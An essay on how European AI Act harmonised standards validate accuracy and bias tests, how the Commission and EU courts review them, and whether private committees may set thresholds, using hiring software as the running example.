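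CEN-CENELEC's draft of EN 18286 takes its definition of validation from metrology, the science of measurement: confirming that the specified requirements are adequate for an intended purpose. The draft gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which can also be validated for human serum. The procedure needs separate validation for serum because other substances in serum could interfere. Similarly, a test that works on applications from software engineers needs new evidence before it is used on applications from nurses. However, the draft applies validation to the AI system rather than to the test, so a provider could validate its system with a test that nobody has validated.

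The most basic requirement is construct validity, which means that a test measures what it is meant to measure. The hiring firm claims to measure how well its software finds suitable applicants, but it actually measures how often the software agrees with a recruiter. If recruiters prefer confident writing to competence, the software can score well by detecting confident writing. One check would be to remove the boasting from some strong applications and see whether the software rates them lower.

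The test should also predict performance in use. Hiring software could be checked by comparing its rankings with how well people later do the job, but employers see the job performance only of people they hire. If the software wrongly rejects every good applicant without a degree, none of them will appear in the data. An employer could hire a few low-ranked applicants at random to find out, but few will want to. Software that predicts equipment failures is much easier to check, because the operator can see whether the equipment fails.

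CEN's computer vision draft recognises part of this problem. It distinguishes intrinsic evaluation, which scores a model on labelled data, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures its effect on an application, such as safer driving. All the metrics in the public part are intrinsic. The draft describes its metrics as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not by themselves guarantee stable performance under other conditions.

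### How laboratories check a test against each other

ISO 5725, an international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same people in one laboratory repeat a test with the same equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories use the same method on identical items. Laboratories estimate both through an interlaboratory comparison, often called a ring trial.

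For the hiring test, an organiser could send the same software and the same written instructions to eight laboratories. Each laboratory would collect old applications, have its own recruiters judge them, and measure how many qualified applicants the software rejects. Each would do this several times. The organiser would then separate the variation within laboratories from the variation between them:

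$$s_R^2 = s_L^2 + s_r^2$$

Here $s_r$ is the standard deviation of repeated results within a laboratory, $s_L$ is the standard deviation between laboratories, and $s_R$ is the reproducibility standard deviation. Suppose the trial finds that $s_r$ is 0.3 percentage points and $s_L$ is 1.2 percentage points. Then $s_R$ is about 1.24 points. Two single results from different laboratories should differ by less than 2.8 times $s_R$, or 3.5 points, in about 95 percent of cases. For two results from the same laboratory, the corresponding limit is 0.8 points.

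Given these numbers, one laboratory could measure 3.5 percent and another 6.5 percent without either making a mistake, so the same software could pass a 5 percent limit in Paris and fail it in Berlin. The hiring firm would probably not notice the problem if it only repeated the test itself, because its own results would agree closely. The committee could tighten the instructions, for example by specifying how many recruiters must judge each application, and then run the trial again. CEN made that kind of change to the toy test when it dropped the wax-removal step.

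Software makes one part of a ring trial easier, because every laboratory can receive an exact copy of the product. But the organiser has to resist making everything else identical too. If all eight laboratories run the same code on the same labelled applications, they will usually get the same answer, and the trial will reveal almost nothing. In real use, providers will collect and label their own data, so the trial needs to include those steps. (Systems that generate text are a partial exception, since they can give different answers to the same question even on one machine.)

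Laboratories can also agree on a wrong result. If recruiters everywhere underrate applicants with foreign names, the results will be highly reproducible, but the test will still measure suitability poorly. A ring trial therefore cannot replace a study of construct validity.

No public evidence shows that anyone ran an interlaboratory comparison for these drafts. Individual experts may have tried the metrics in their own work, and many of the metrics have long been used in research. This is useful evidence about the formulas, but little evidence of whether two firms following the same European standard on their own data would reach the same conclusion.

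### What reviews of AI tests have found

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies from the previous ten years on the shortcomings of AI benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared set of test questions or data with a fixed way of scoring. The shortcomings include biased datasets, poor documentation and benchmarks that do not measure what they claim to. Models may also have seen the test questions in training, and developers can tune a product to a well-known benchmark without making it better at anything else.

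The review shows that benchmarks can fail in many ways, but not how often they do, because the team selected studies that discuss shortcomings. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing how often. Twenty-nine expert reviewers examined 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences, recording what each one claimed to measure, which tasks it used and how it scored them. Only 16 percent used statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest had no formal way to tell whether a small lead was due to chance. The reviewers also found recurring problems in how researchers defined abstract qualities such as "safety" and "robustness". They recommended that benchmark developers define precisely what they want to measure, analyse errors and justify the claim that the test measures it.

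These were research benchmarks, mostly for comparing general models. A provider testing a narrow product for legal purposes might well be more careful, and its job is easier in one respect, since "rejects qualified applicants for nursing posts" is much more specific than "reasons well". But the provider wants its product to pass, while an academic who develops a benchmark has less at stake in any one model's score. The reviews are a good reason not to assume that a test is valid just because many people use it.

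ETUC reported that in early 2026 the international AI committee voted on a proposed standard, ISO/IEC 26582, for assessing whether an AI system functions correctly, and approved a separate project on evaluating large language models. Both were at the very start of the standards process, so neither could have supplied validated methods for the European drafts.

### Requiring good measurement without approving a benchmark

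A defender of the drafts could reply that a standard doesn't have to endorse any benchmark. It can require each provider to define what it wants to measure, use data that resemble real use, report uncertainty and keep evidence that the test is suitable. This approach fits the general requirements that the JRC wanted for choosing metrics and thresholds. It also avoids some of the worst problems described in the reviews, because developers have no public test set to train on and providers can replace their test data when applicants change how they write.

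This is a good answer to the objection that European law would freeze a flawed benchmark. It is less convincing on validation, because it moves the work from one committee to every provider. A ring trial would cost the hiring firm far more than it could justify for one product, and its competitors would have to repeat it. Most firms would probably only write a plausible explanation of why their test is suitable.

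The standard could instead have providers supply evidence about their own data and users, while a public body validates a few common procedures, such as how recruiters should label old applications. A provider that used a validated procedure would only have to show that it had followed the instructions. The pass mark would still be undecided, but two firms' results would be roughly comparable.

### Who could validate the methods

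National metrology institutes are the obvious candidates to run ring trials, because they routinely organise such comparisons for physical and chemical measurements. France's institute, LNE, has also long evaluated AI, including speech and translation software. In 2021 it introduced a certification scheme for the processes companies use to develop AI, but that scheme does not validate the metrics in the European drafts.

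The Joint Research Centre has experience validating tests outside AI. It hosts the EU's reference laboratory for alternatives to animal testing, which coordinates studies of whether a new test can identify harmful chemicals. Several laboratories test samples without knowing what they are, and experts compare the results with what is already known about the chemicals. A similar study for AI could send laboratories several hiring programs, some with planted faults, and check whether the draft test finds them. So far, the Centre's published contributions on AI tests are mainly advice and reviews, including its 2024 brief and the review of benchmarks.

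Under Article 84 of the AI Act, the Commission designates Union AI testing support structures. Their tasks under EU market surveillance law are to test products for authorities, give independent advice and develop new methods of analysis. They could therefore validate a method, but their main role is to help authorities check products. There is no public record of one testing a draft standard.

Research consortia have money and access to real users. Since 2023 the EU has co-funded four groups of facilities where developers can test AI products under realistic conditions, in manufacturing, health care, farming and cities. None of the four specialises in hiring or credit scoring. According to ETUC, JTC 21 has given formal liaison status to COBALT, an EU research project on cybersecurity certification. This lets the project contribute to the committee's work, though on security rather than accuracy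 or bias.

Any of these bodies would have barely enough time. The accuracy draft is already likely to be late for the start of the high-risk rules, and a ring trial with several laboratories could easily take a year. The trial could run while the committee drafts and votes, with the results going into the first revision. Until that revision, providers would rely on a test without anyone having measured how much its results vary between laboratories.

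## How the Commission and the courts check a finished standard

Before the Commission cites a standard, it must assess whether the standard satisfies the legal requirements that its annex lists as covered. This is a legal assessment, so the Commission could cite an accuracy standard even if its test were poor or no two laboratories had ever compared the results they got with it. A standard with an excellent test could still fail. Suppose eight laboratories found that the engineer's test for hiring software gives nearly the same result everywhere, but the standard's annex listed the AI Act's rules on human oversight as also covered by the test. The Commission would have to reject that claim, because counting wrongly rejected applicants doesn't show whether a recruiter can overrule the software.

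Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, provides the main controls. Under Article 10, the Commission requests standards, assesses whether the drafts comply with its request, and must publish a standard's reference "without delay" if the standard satisfies the law. Under Article 11, a member state or the European Parliament can object. The courts become involved last, and only if someone brings a case.

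### Observers in the committee

The European Commission first checks a standard while the experts are still writing it. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission reported that it had registered seven officials as non-voting observers in JTC 21. Five belong to the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. The other two, who work on cybersecurity and on coordinating digital standards, are less active.

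The observers explain the law to the experts and look for faults that would later prevent citation. According to the Commission, such faults often emerged late when it relied on outside consultants, and committees then had to revise standards they thought they had finished.

### The review before citation

Those outside consultants are called HAS consultants, after "harmonised standards", and the Commission can hire them when it lacks the expertise to assess a standard itself. CEN-CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal* describes the usual procedure, in which a consultant assesses a mature draft before the public enquiry and the working group must record how it has dealt with the comments. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Webinar task force action plan* (2023), a finding of non-compliance is no reason for rejection if the committee documents how it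 addressed the problems.

The Commission chose to have its own staff in two AI Office units assess the AI standards, with help from the Joint Research Centre. Five of the seven observers work in one of these units, so officials may have to judge wording that they or their colleagues encouraged. They will understand the text better than a consultant seeing it for the first time, but will also find it more awkward to reject.

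The European Commission's *Verification of conditions for the publication of references of harmonised standards* (2016) divides the review into three steps. Officials first check formalities, such as whether the standard falls under a request and whether anyone has raised concerns about inclusiveness. They also check that its binding references are to published standards. CEN's computer vision draft would have trouble passing this check if CEN offered it for citation today, because it relies on clauses from an unfinished edition of ISO/IEC 4213.

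In the second step, officials identify which legal requirements the standard is meant to cover and which clauses are meant to satisfy each one. In the third, they judge whether the standard satisfies each requirement well enough, considering the law, the Commission's request and the state of the art. If the standard clearly fails one requirement, the Commission should normally refuse to cite it. In justified cases, it can instead cite the standard with a notice that removes the presumption of conformity for that requirement, much as it did with passwords in EN 18031.

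Under its review procedure, the Commission seeks "sufficient (but not absolute) certainty" that a standard is right, and accepts that a thorough technical assessment is not always appropriate. Officials can therefore approve the hiring test after reading the instructions, without running it or checking whether different laboratories get the same result.

Being strict at this point makes sense because, according to the same procedure, removing or restricting a citation later is "much more cumbersome".

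### The February 2025 review

The Commission tried out its in-house review in February 2025, when about a dozen officials from several units and the Joint Research Centre read all the draft AI standards. The request covers ten areas, so there was roughly one official for each.

They found three main kinds of fault. The first was the "granularity" of the technical requirements, meaning how detailed they were. The Commission gave no examples, but a clause that only requires a provider to measure accuracy "suitably" would be too vague to check. The second was the interplay between the standards. For instance, if the accuracy and risk management standards each referred to the other for the threshold, a provider could follow both and never find out how to set one. The third was the structure and scope of the standards.

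The Commission concluded that the exercise had helped the experts and confirmed that its own staff could do the job. But finding faults in early drafts is easier than deciding whether a finished standard is good enough. The review also did not stabilise the accuracy work. JTC 21 started a new accuracy project in August 2026, so the officials will eventually have to assess a text that may differ a lot from the one they read.

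### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission had already assessed one finished standard, ISO/IEC 42001, and decided that it was unsuitable for supporting Article 17 of the Act, on quality management. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the first sign came in May 2024, when the AI Office indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act.

The Commission's two reasons were that the standard and the Act define "risk" differently and that their management systems have different aims. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on the organisation's objectives, and that effect can be positive.

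The difference could change what the hiring firm works on first. Suppose its software wrongly rejects many applicants over 50, and none of the employers who buy it have noticed. The firm is also at risk of losing its largest customer over slow technical support. Under a system built around its own objectives, the firm could reasonably fix support first. The Act treats the rejections as a relevant harm, but not the loss of a customer. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires organisations to assess how their AI affects people, so the two differ in emphasis, but the Commission considered the difference serious enough to rule the standard out.

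A company can still use ISO/IEC 42001 to run its AI work sensibly, but doing so gives it no presumption of conformity.

### Would "set your own threshold" pass?

For the final review, the Commission will use a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC and that officials already used in February 2025. Three of its criteria matter most for thresholds. A standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and able to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, rather than the competence or resources of the company that makes it.

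An invented open clause for hiring software might read, "The provider shall set an appropriate limit on wrongly rejected applicants, and the system shall meet it." A bounded clause would also let the provider set the limit, but only before the test and no higher than the error rate of experienced recruiters on the same applications. An independent panel would decide which applicants are qualified. If the recruiters wrongly rejected 8 percent of the qualified applicants, the provider could set a limit of 6 percent but not 12.

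| Criterion | Open clause | Bounded clause |
|---|---|---|
| No arbitrary choices | Fails, because a provider could choose 2 percent or 40 | Mostly passes, though the choice of recruiters affects the maximum |
| Reproducible and objectively verifiable | An inspector can check the result against the limit, but not whether the limit is appropriate | Passes if the standard specifies how to choose the recruiters, panel and applications |
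| About the product, not the company | Partly, since the provider sets the limit and the system must meet it | Partly, for the same reason |

The third criterion is less of a problem than it seems. The committee could rewrite either clause as "the system shall meet the limit stated in its documentation", which describes the product without changing the substance. The criterion also fits the AI Act poorly, because the Act puts duties on providers. EN 18286 mostly regulates the company too, and the Commission still cited it. The 2016 procedure allows this, because management system requirements are a problem under it only when the Commission hasn't asked for them.

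The open clause also has more serious problems. The 2016 procedure lists it as a fault when a standard provides "only an assessment method" without the result to be achieved. CEN-CENELEC tells its committees not to use phrases such as "sufficiently strong" because they are subjective, and "appropriate limit" has the same problem. Its guidance also treats a standard as contradicting EU law if it lets its users decide on the specification.

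A committee could defend the clause by pointing to the Commission's request, which lets providers select their accuracy levels. The Commission also expressly allowed "process-based" specifications. Under the 2016 procedure, leaving a choice to the company is grounds for objection only if the legislator did not provide for that choice. Article 9 of the Act doesn't specify who defines the thresholds, so the committee could argue that legislators left the choice to the provider.

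This defence works for the duty to declare accuracy in Article 15(3), but not for the duty to reach an appropriate level in Article 15(1). A standard can let the provider choose a number without accepting every number it might choose. On a strict reading, the Commission should therefore either refuse to cite the open clause in support of Article 15(1) or add a notice excluding that paragraph.

The Commission might not be this strict. It has cited EN ISO 14971, which lets medical device makers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, and it will be under pressure to cite a standard before December 2027. The bounded clause would be much easier to defend, and it still wouldn't require the committee to agree on a number.

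### Reviewing content without writing it

The Commission has changed how it describes its own role. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the Ombudsman's inquiry, quotes an earlier statement in which the Commission denied responsibility for what standards organisations produce and how they produce it. The Ombudsman found this difficult to reconcile with recent case law.

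In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and confirm that the final standards comply with the law. However, it maintained that if a standard follows the proper procedure and matches the legal requirements, it has no power to interfere in the technical content. (The inquiry closed in November 2026 without a finding of maladministration, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026).)

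This division of labour makes sense for most clauses but works badly for thresholds. The law requires software to keep logs, for example, and the committee can choose the file format without any official needing an opinion on it. But Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so nobody can decide whether a 5 percent limit matches the law without deciding whether 5 percent is good enough.

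Suppose the officials would have preferred 3 percent but think 5 percent is within the appropriate range. Article 10 then obliges the Commission to cite the standard without delay. If they think 5 percent is too lax, they must refuse or restrict the citation. They can't write 3 percent into the text, but a committee that has just had 5 percent refused will probably ask the observers what threshold would be accepted. The Commission's influence therefore depends on how wide a range it considers appropriate, which neither the Act nor the checklist specifies.

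The Commission could set a numerical threshold itself only by adopting common specifications. When it replied to the Ombudsman, it wasn't planning to adopt any, but it promised to reconsider if the finished standards didn't satisfy the law. Meanwhile, it was considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the delays. Guidance would help the hiring firm choose a limit but wouldn't give the firm a presumption of conformity.

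### Objections by member states and the Parliament

Once a standard has legal effect, a member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection if it believes the standard does not "entirely satisfy" the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. An objection can also come before citation, and officials check for one under the 2016 procedure.

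Under this wording, the Commission may cite a standard that *sufficiently* satisfies the law, but an objector needs to show only that the standard doesn't satisfy it *entirely*. If the Dutch government had evidence that hiring software within the 5 percent limit still wrongly rejected far too many disabled applicants, it could object even though the Commission had reviewed the standard carefully.

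But the Commission decides the objection, so it would be reconsidering its own approval. The objector must also argue that the standard falls short of the law, not just that 3 percent would be a better policy. Consumer groups, trade unions and rejected applicants can't make a formal objection themselves and would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to make one.

In its request for AI standards, the European Commission urged public authorities to take part at every stage of drafting, partly so that they wouldn't object to the standards afterwards.

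### James Elliott and the sulphur limit

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, first considered its power over harmonised standards in a dispute about crushed stone. Irish Asphalt had supplied rock aggregate for a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. Cracks appeared in the floors and ceilings, and the building became unusable. The builder, James Elliott Construction, paid for the repairs and sued Irish Asphalt for breach of contract. The Irish High Court found that the cause was pyrite, a sulphur-containing mineral that can swell when exposed to air and moisture.

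The contract required the aggregate to meet an Irish standard, according to Utrecht University's RENFORCE Blog. That standard was the national version of EN 13242:2002, a harmonised standard that CEN had written to support the EU's construction products directive. The Irish Supreme Court was unsure about the legal nature of such a document and sent several questions to the European Court of Justice. Medzmariashvili notes in *Opening the ECJ’s Door to Harmonised European Standards* that nobody had previously asked the Court whether it could rule on harmonised standards.

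The Court of Justice of the European Union (2016) held that it could interpret EN 13242, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body wrote it. It relied partly on the Commission's control of the process, including its "detailed monitoring" of the standards organisations. That reasoning made it difficult for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for the standards.

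The builder gained less from the ruling than this might suggest. *Court of Justice of the European Union ruling on pyrite case*, a note by the Irish law firm William Fry, explains that the directive presumed compliant products fit for use so they could move freely between countries. The Court held that this presumption does not apply when a national court decides whether a seller has kept its contract. The same reasoning would probably matter for AI. If an employer sued the hiring firm because the software kept rejecting good applicants, following a cited standard would not be a sufficient defence.

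One of the Irish questions concerned a threshold. As EU Law Radar reproduces it, the Supreme Court asked whether EN 13242 set a limit for total sulphur that aggregate had to meet to benefit from any presumption of fitness. The Court of Justice did not answer this question because it arose only if the answer to an earlier one about the presumption was "yes", and that answer was "no". An answer would have settled only whether the standard contained a binding limit, not whether that limit was strict enough to prevent cracks.

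The Commission responded to the judgment within three weeks by issuing its 2016 procedure for reviewing standards. It later moved citations of standards from the notices part of the Official Journal to the legislation part. It also counts its handbook on standardisation among the steps it took after the judgment, although the handbook is dated exactly a year before the judgment.

Lawyers disagreed about what "part of EU law" implied. The *Legal opinion on the European system of harmonised standards* (2024) argues that the phrase concerns only the Court's jurisdiction to answer questions from national courts. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, sees the judgment as opening the way to a closer relationship between judges and technical standards. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP’s ‘European Standards’ Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*,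 go further and read it as a warning that the Court would also assess whether standards are lawful.

### Public.Resource.Org and access to the text

In the second case, two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on testing for nickel. National standards bodies sell these documents, and the Commission refused in order to protect commercial interests. The EU's lower court, the General Court, agreed with the Commission.

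On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that decision. According to the Commission's summary of the judgment, the rule of law requires free access to EU law, and harmonised standards are part of EU law because of their legal effects. There was therefore an overriding public interest in disclosing the four standards. The judgment is hard to reconcile with the narrow reading of James Elliott, because this case did not involve questions from a national court.

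A rejected job applicant can now ask the Commission for a cited AI standard and read what the software had to achieve. The Commission acknowledged in its 2025 request that people may ask for these standards. Access helps anyone who wants to dispute a threshold, because it is hard to argue that a limit is too lax without knowing how the standard measures it.

In its judgment, the Court did not decide whether copyright can protect a harmonised standard, or whether the Commission must put every cited standard online without waiting for a request. It also did not address drafts. The Commission argues that the ruling gives no right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions, because a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. That is a fair reading, since the case was about cited standards. But the EU's law on access to documents also allows for an overriding public interest in disclosing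 other documents, and someone could argue that this covers a draft standard that will affect who gets a job.

If the Commission is correct, the public has a right to see the text only once it has become difficult to change. The experts may have settled the 5 percent limit in drafts written before the public enquiry, and those drafts remain closed to the public.

### Has a court ever reviewed a threshold?

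The EU courts appear never to have ruled on whether a numerical limit in a harmonised standard was strict enough. The Court did not rule on the sulphur limit in James Elliott, and Public.Resource.Org was about who could read the standards.

A German case came closer in one respect, because it began with formal objections. Germany argued that harmonised standards for construction products, including wood flooring, did not properly cover the release of dangerous substances. The Commission did not grant what Germany requested, and the General Court dismissed Germany's challenge in 2019. But Germany was objecting to what it thought the standards left out, not to a limit they contained.

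A court could still change a threshold in practice by interpreting it. Suppose a cited standard allows hiring software to wrongly reject "no more than 5 percent of qualified applicants, having regard to age". In a test of 1,000 qualified applicants, the software rejects 40, or 4 percent. It rejects 16 of the 200 who are over 50, or 8 percent. The software passes if the limit applies to all applicants together but fails if it applies to each age group. A national court hearing a rejected applicant's claim could ask the Court of Justice which reading is correct, and the answer would bind every provider that relied on the standard.

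Challenging the limit itself would be much harder. A challenger would most likely contest the Commission's decision to cite the standard, which is a formal legal act. When a decision rests on a complex technical assessment, EU judges usually look for a manifest error and do not substitute their own view. They would probably find such an error in a limit of 50 percent. To reject a limit of 5 percent, they would have to find that no reasonable official could have considered it appropriate, and the Act would give them almost no basis for judging that.

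## Whether a private committee may make the value judgment in a threshold

If judges would rarely overturn a limit of 5 percent, the people who wrote it have in effect decided the matter. Several legal scholars doubt that a private committee should have that power. Put in its fullest form, the argument against it has five steps:

1. Whoever sets a threshold for errors, or for unequal treatment of groups, decides who bears the harm.
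2. That decision is political and affects fundamental rights.
3. EU law limits how much discretion public institutions may hand to private bodies.
4. Harmonised standards are voluntary, but in practice companies have to follow them.
5. So the committees of CEN and CENELEC should not set such thresholds.

The conclusion can rest on a legal claim, that EU law forbids the arrangement, or on a democratic claim, that people should be able to hold someone to account for such a decision whether or not the law forbids it. Some of the replies are much stronger against the legal claim than against the democratic one.

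### Who gets the interviews

A hypothetical employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and has time for 510 interviews. Its ranking software picks 300 men and 210 women, so the selection rates are 30 and 21 percent. Most of the gap comes from one rule that gives points for an unbroken work history, because more women than men have taken time off to look after children.

JTC 21 could put a minimum ratio between the two rates in its bias standard. The ratio here is 0.70. With equal numbers of male and female applicants and $N$ interviews, a minimum ratio of $r$ leaves the men with at most $N/(1+r)$ interviews:

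| Minimum ratio | Men interviewed | Women interviewed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 210 |
| 0.8 | 283 | 227 |
| 0.9 | 268 | 242 |
| 1.0 | 255 | 255 |

Raising the minimum from 0.8 to 0.9 moves 15 interviews from men to women. Experts can find out how well an unbroken work history predicts good work. If it predicts nothing, the vendor should drop the rule. If it predicts a little, each step down the table makes the employer's selection somewhat less accurate, and knowing statistics doesn't help anyone decide whether that loss is acceptable.

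An engineer could object that standards committees have always distributed harm. The performance levels for machines define how often a press may fail to stop, and few people call that unconstitutional. The objection is a good one, because the first step of the argument, taken alone, would also count against those machine standards. One difference is that a more reliable press is safer for every worker and costs only money, while a stricter ratio helps some applicants at the expense of others. But this difference isn't sharp, since money spent on guards can come out of wages. Defenders of the argument therefore have to rely mainly on fundamental rights to set AI apart.

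### What discrimination law leaves open

EU directives ban indirect discrimination but set no minimum ratio, so a committee that chose one might be doing more than applying a value choice legislators had already made. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule, such as awarding points for an unbroken work history, puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer shows that the rule serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary.

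The Court of Justice came close to discussing a threshold in *Seymour-Smith* (1999), about a British rule that only employees with two years' service could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The gap looks larger when measured by who failed the condition, since 31.1 percent of women did so against 22.6 percent of men, which made the rule 1.4 times as likely to exclude a woman. In a 2015 case about electricity meters in a Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the Court held that a disadvantage need not be serious or obvious to count.

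A minimum ratio of 0.8 would therefore not match the law. An employer with a ratio of 0.70 may be acting lawfully if it can justify its rule, and an employer with a ratio of 0.85 may be acting unlawfully. Meeting the standard would not protect the employer from a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act's requirements.

EU legislators sometimes set numerical thresholds in equality law themselves. Under the 2023 pay transparency directive, a gap of at least 5 percent between the average pay of women and men in the same category of workers can oblige a larger employer to review its pay together with workers' representatives. The employer avoids the review if it can justify the gap or closes it within six months. A gap of that size does not by itself establish discrimination.

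A hiring ratio could work the same way. A bad trigger would probably do less damage than a bad pass mark, but the committee choosing it would still be deciding how much inequality requires no explanation.

### Fundamental rights in a product standard

Product laws usually protect health and safety. Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, describes the reference to fundamental rights as unprecedented in laws built on the New Legislative Framework. She reports that some people think rights are a matter for the EU's political institutions and have no place in standards, while others want rights built into the standards and even into the design of AI systems.

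Ho-Dac, a law professor who volunteers on the French standards committee for AI, takes the second view. Many of the risks of high-risk AI are to rights, so a standard for reducing those risks has to deal with rights. She does not think this means legislators have given up defending rights.

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that standardisation bodies with no experience of fundamental rights would do the real rule-making. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Gornet and Maxwell doubt that a method developed for product safety can settle which risks to fundamental rights are acceptable.

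These positions differ less than they seem to. A committee can bring rights into the standard by requiring vendors to measure and report selection rates by sex, without deciding which ratio of those rates is acceptable. Ho-Dac's case for including rights doesn't depend on the committee making that decision.

CEN and CENELEC dispute that they are a closed private club. In a statement quoted in Zazoom's *CEN e CENELEC intervengono sulla proposta della Commissione UE per la revisione* (2026), they describe an independent, consensus-based partnership that brings together industry, small firms, public authorities, consumers, researchers and civil society through national participation. How well these groups are represented is a question of fact, but if they all take part, a committee may know more about hiring than a parliament does. Even then, the groups can consent only for the people they represent,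 and nobody on the committee has a mandate from job applicants.

A stronger defence is that Parliament and the Council chose this system. They knew that "appropriate" was vague and that private committees would fill in the detail, and they can change the law if they dislike the result. Legislators can generally leave details to others, but EU case law limits how much they can leave and to whom.

### The Meroni doctrine

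The limit comes from a dispute about scrap metal. In the 1950s the High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, let two private bodies in Brussels run a scheme that evened out the price of scrap for steelmakers. Meroni, an Italian steel company, contested the amount it had to pay.

In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled in Meroni's favour. The High Authority could delegate clearly defined executive powers if it could strictly review their use against objective criteria it had set. It could not delegate wide discretion to make policy, because the private body's choices would then replace the High Authority's.

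On a strict reading, a committee could choose how to calculate the selection ratio but not whether the minimum should be 0.8 or 0.9. The Commission's request and the AI Act contain no objective criterion for choosing between the two numbers.

The Court has since become more flexible. In 2014 it rejected a British challenge to the power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, which is betting that a share price will fall. ESMA could use the power only if something threatened financial markets or stability and national authorities had not dealt with the threat adequately. Courts could also review its decisions. The Court considered these limits sufficient, even though judging a threat to financial stability takes a good deal of discretion.

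This softening may not extend to CEN and CENELEC. The Court pointed out that the bodies in *Meroni* were private, whereas EU legislators had created ESMA as a public agency. Still, the ESMA judgment suggests how legislators could make a delegation legally safer. They could, for example, tell the committee to choose a minimum ratio between 0.8 and 1, list the evidence it must consider, and let anyone affected challenge the result.

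A more basic objection is that no power has been delegated. CEN is free to publish standards on any subject, and they acquire legal effect only because the AI Act provides for it and the Commission cites them. Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, the Advocate General who advised the Court in *James Elliott*, nevertheless called the arrangement a "controlled" legislative delegation. The Court appears never to have decided whether *Meroni* applies to harmonised standards, so the legality of these thresholds is unsettled.

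### Voluntary for whom?

A committee arguably imposes nothing on companies that can ignore its standard. This argument is stronger for hiring software than for face recognition, because the maker of hiring software may assess its own compliance whether or not it follows a standard. In the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, however, the Court of Justice observed that showing compliance by another route may be difficult or even impossible because of the administrative obstacles and the cost. A firm with 12 employees probably couldn't afford the alternative, though a large vendor perhaps could.

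The reply also has a problem that doesn't depend on cost. The standard is voluntary for the vendor, but a woman whose application the software ranks has no say in whether the vendor follows it. Pointing out that the standard is voluntary may be an adequate reply to a vendor who thinks a limit of 0.9 is too strict, but not to an applicant who thinks 0.8 is too lax, and she is the person the threshold should protect.

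### Whether citation makes it a public decision

The Commission reviews every harmonised standard before citing it, so one could treat the citation as the real decision and the committee's text as a proposal. A 2024 judgment about a failed bank gives this view some support. In June 2017 the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, adopted a plan to sell Banco Popular of Spain for one euro, and the Commission endorsed the plan the same day. An investor sued the Board, but the Court of Justice held that the investor should have sued the Commission, because the plan had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The Court relied partly on *Meroni*, reasoning that the agency could not take such a discretionary decision alone.

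By analogy, a committee's ratio of 0.8 would become the Commission's ratio once the Commission cited the standard, and the Commission would have to answer for it. But the banking rules let the Commission object to the discretionary parts of a plan, whereas it maintains that it may not interfere in the technical content of standards. The value judgment can't plausibly be the Commission's own if the Commission says it has no power over it.

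In the review, officials can also only veto a ratio, because they have to accept any ratio within the appropriate range. A veto may be enough to satisfy *Meroni*, but it answers the democratic claim less well, because nobody accountable to the public ever has to explain why the ratio is 0.8.

### If the provider chooses instead

A committee could avoid making the value judgment by prescribing a process and leaving the choice to someone else. *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024) examines this option. On the first pathway, the standards bodies answer the hard questions themselves, which raises doubts about their democratic legitimacy. On the second, they write down only what people already agree on. The paper uses the history of one major standards organisation to show that it has usually taken the second pathway. The open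 questions then pass to AI developers and users, while the finished standard gives a false sense of safety.

For the hiring software, the second pathway could produce a clause requiring the vendor to set and document "a justified minimum ratio". The vendor, which earns more if its product passes, would then make the value judgment instead of the committee.

Letting vendors set the threshold is less democratic than leaving it to a committee. A committee has to hold a public enquiry, answer comments and win a vote of national bodies, and trade unions have at least a chance to object, whereas a vendor can set its ratio at 0.7 in an internal meeting. Vendors can also choose different ratios, so an applicant's protection depends on which product the employer bought.

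The law leaves many judgments to companies. A driver or a builder must take reasonable care, and nobody calls that an unlawful delegation, because a court can later decide that the care was not reasonable. The delegation argument therefore depends on who makes the final decision. If the standard gives a presumption only for how the vendor measures and reports the ratio, an inspector can still conclude that 0.7 is too low. But if the presumption also covers whether the chosen ratio is appropriate, the inspector has to prove that it is not, and the vendor comes close to making the final decision. A process standard avoids the delegation problem only if its presumption does not cover the value judgment.

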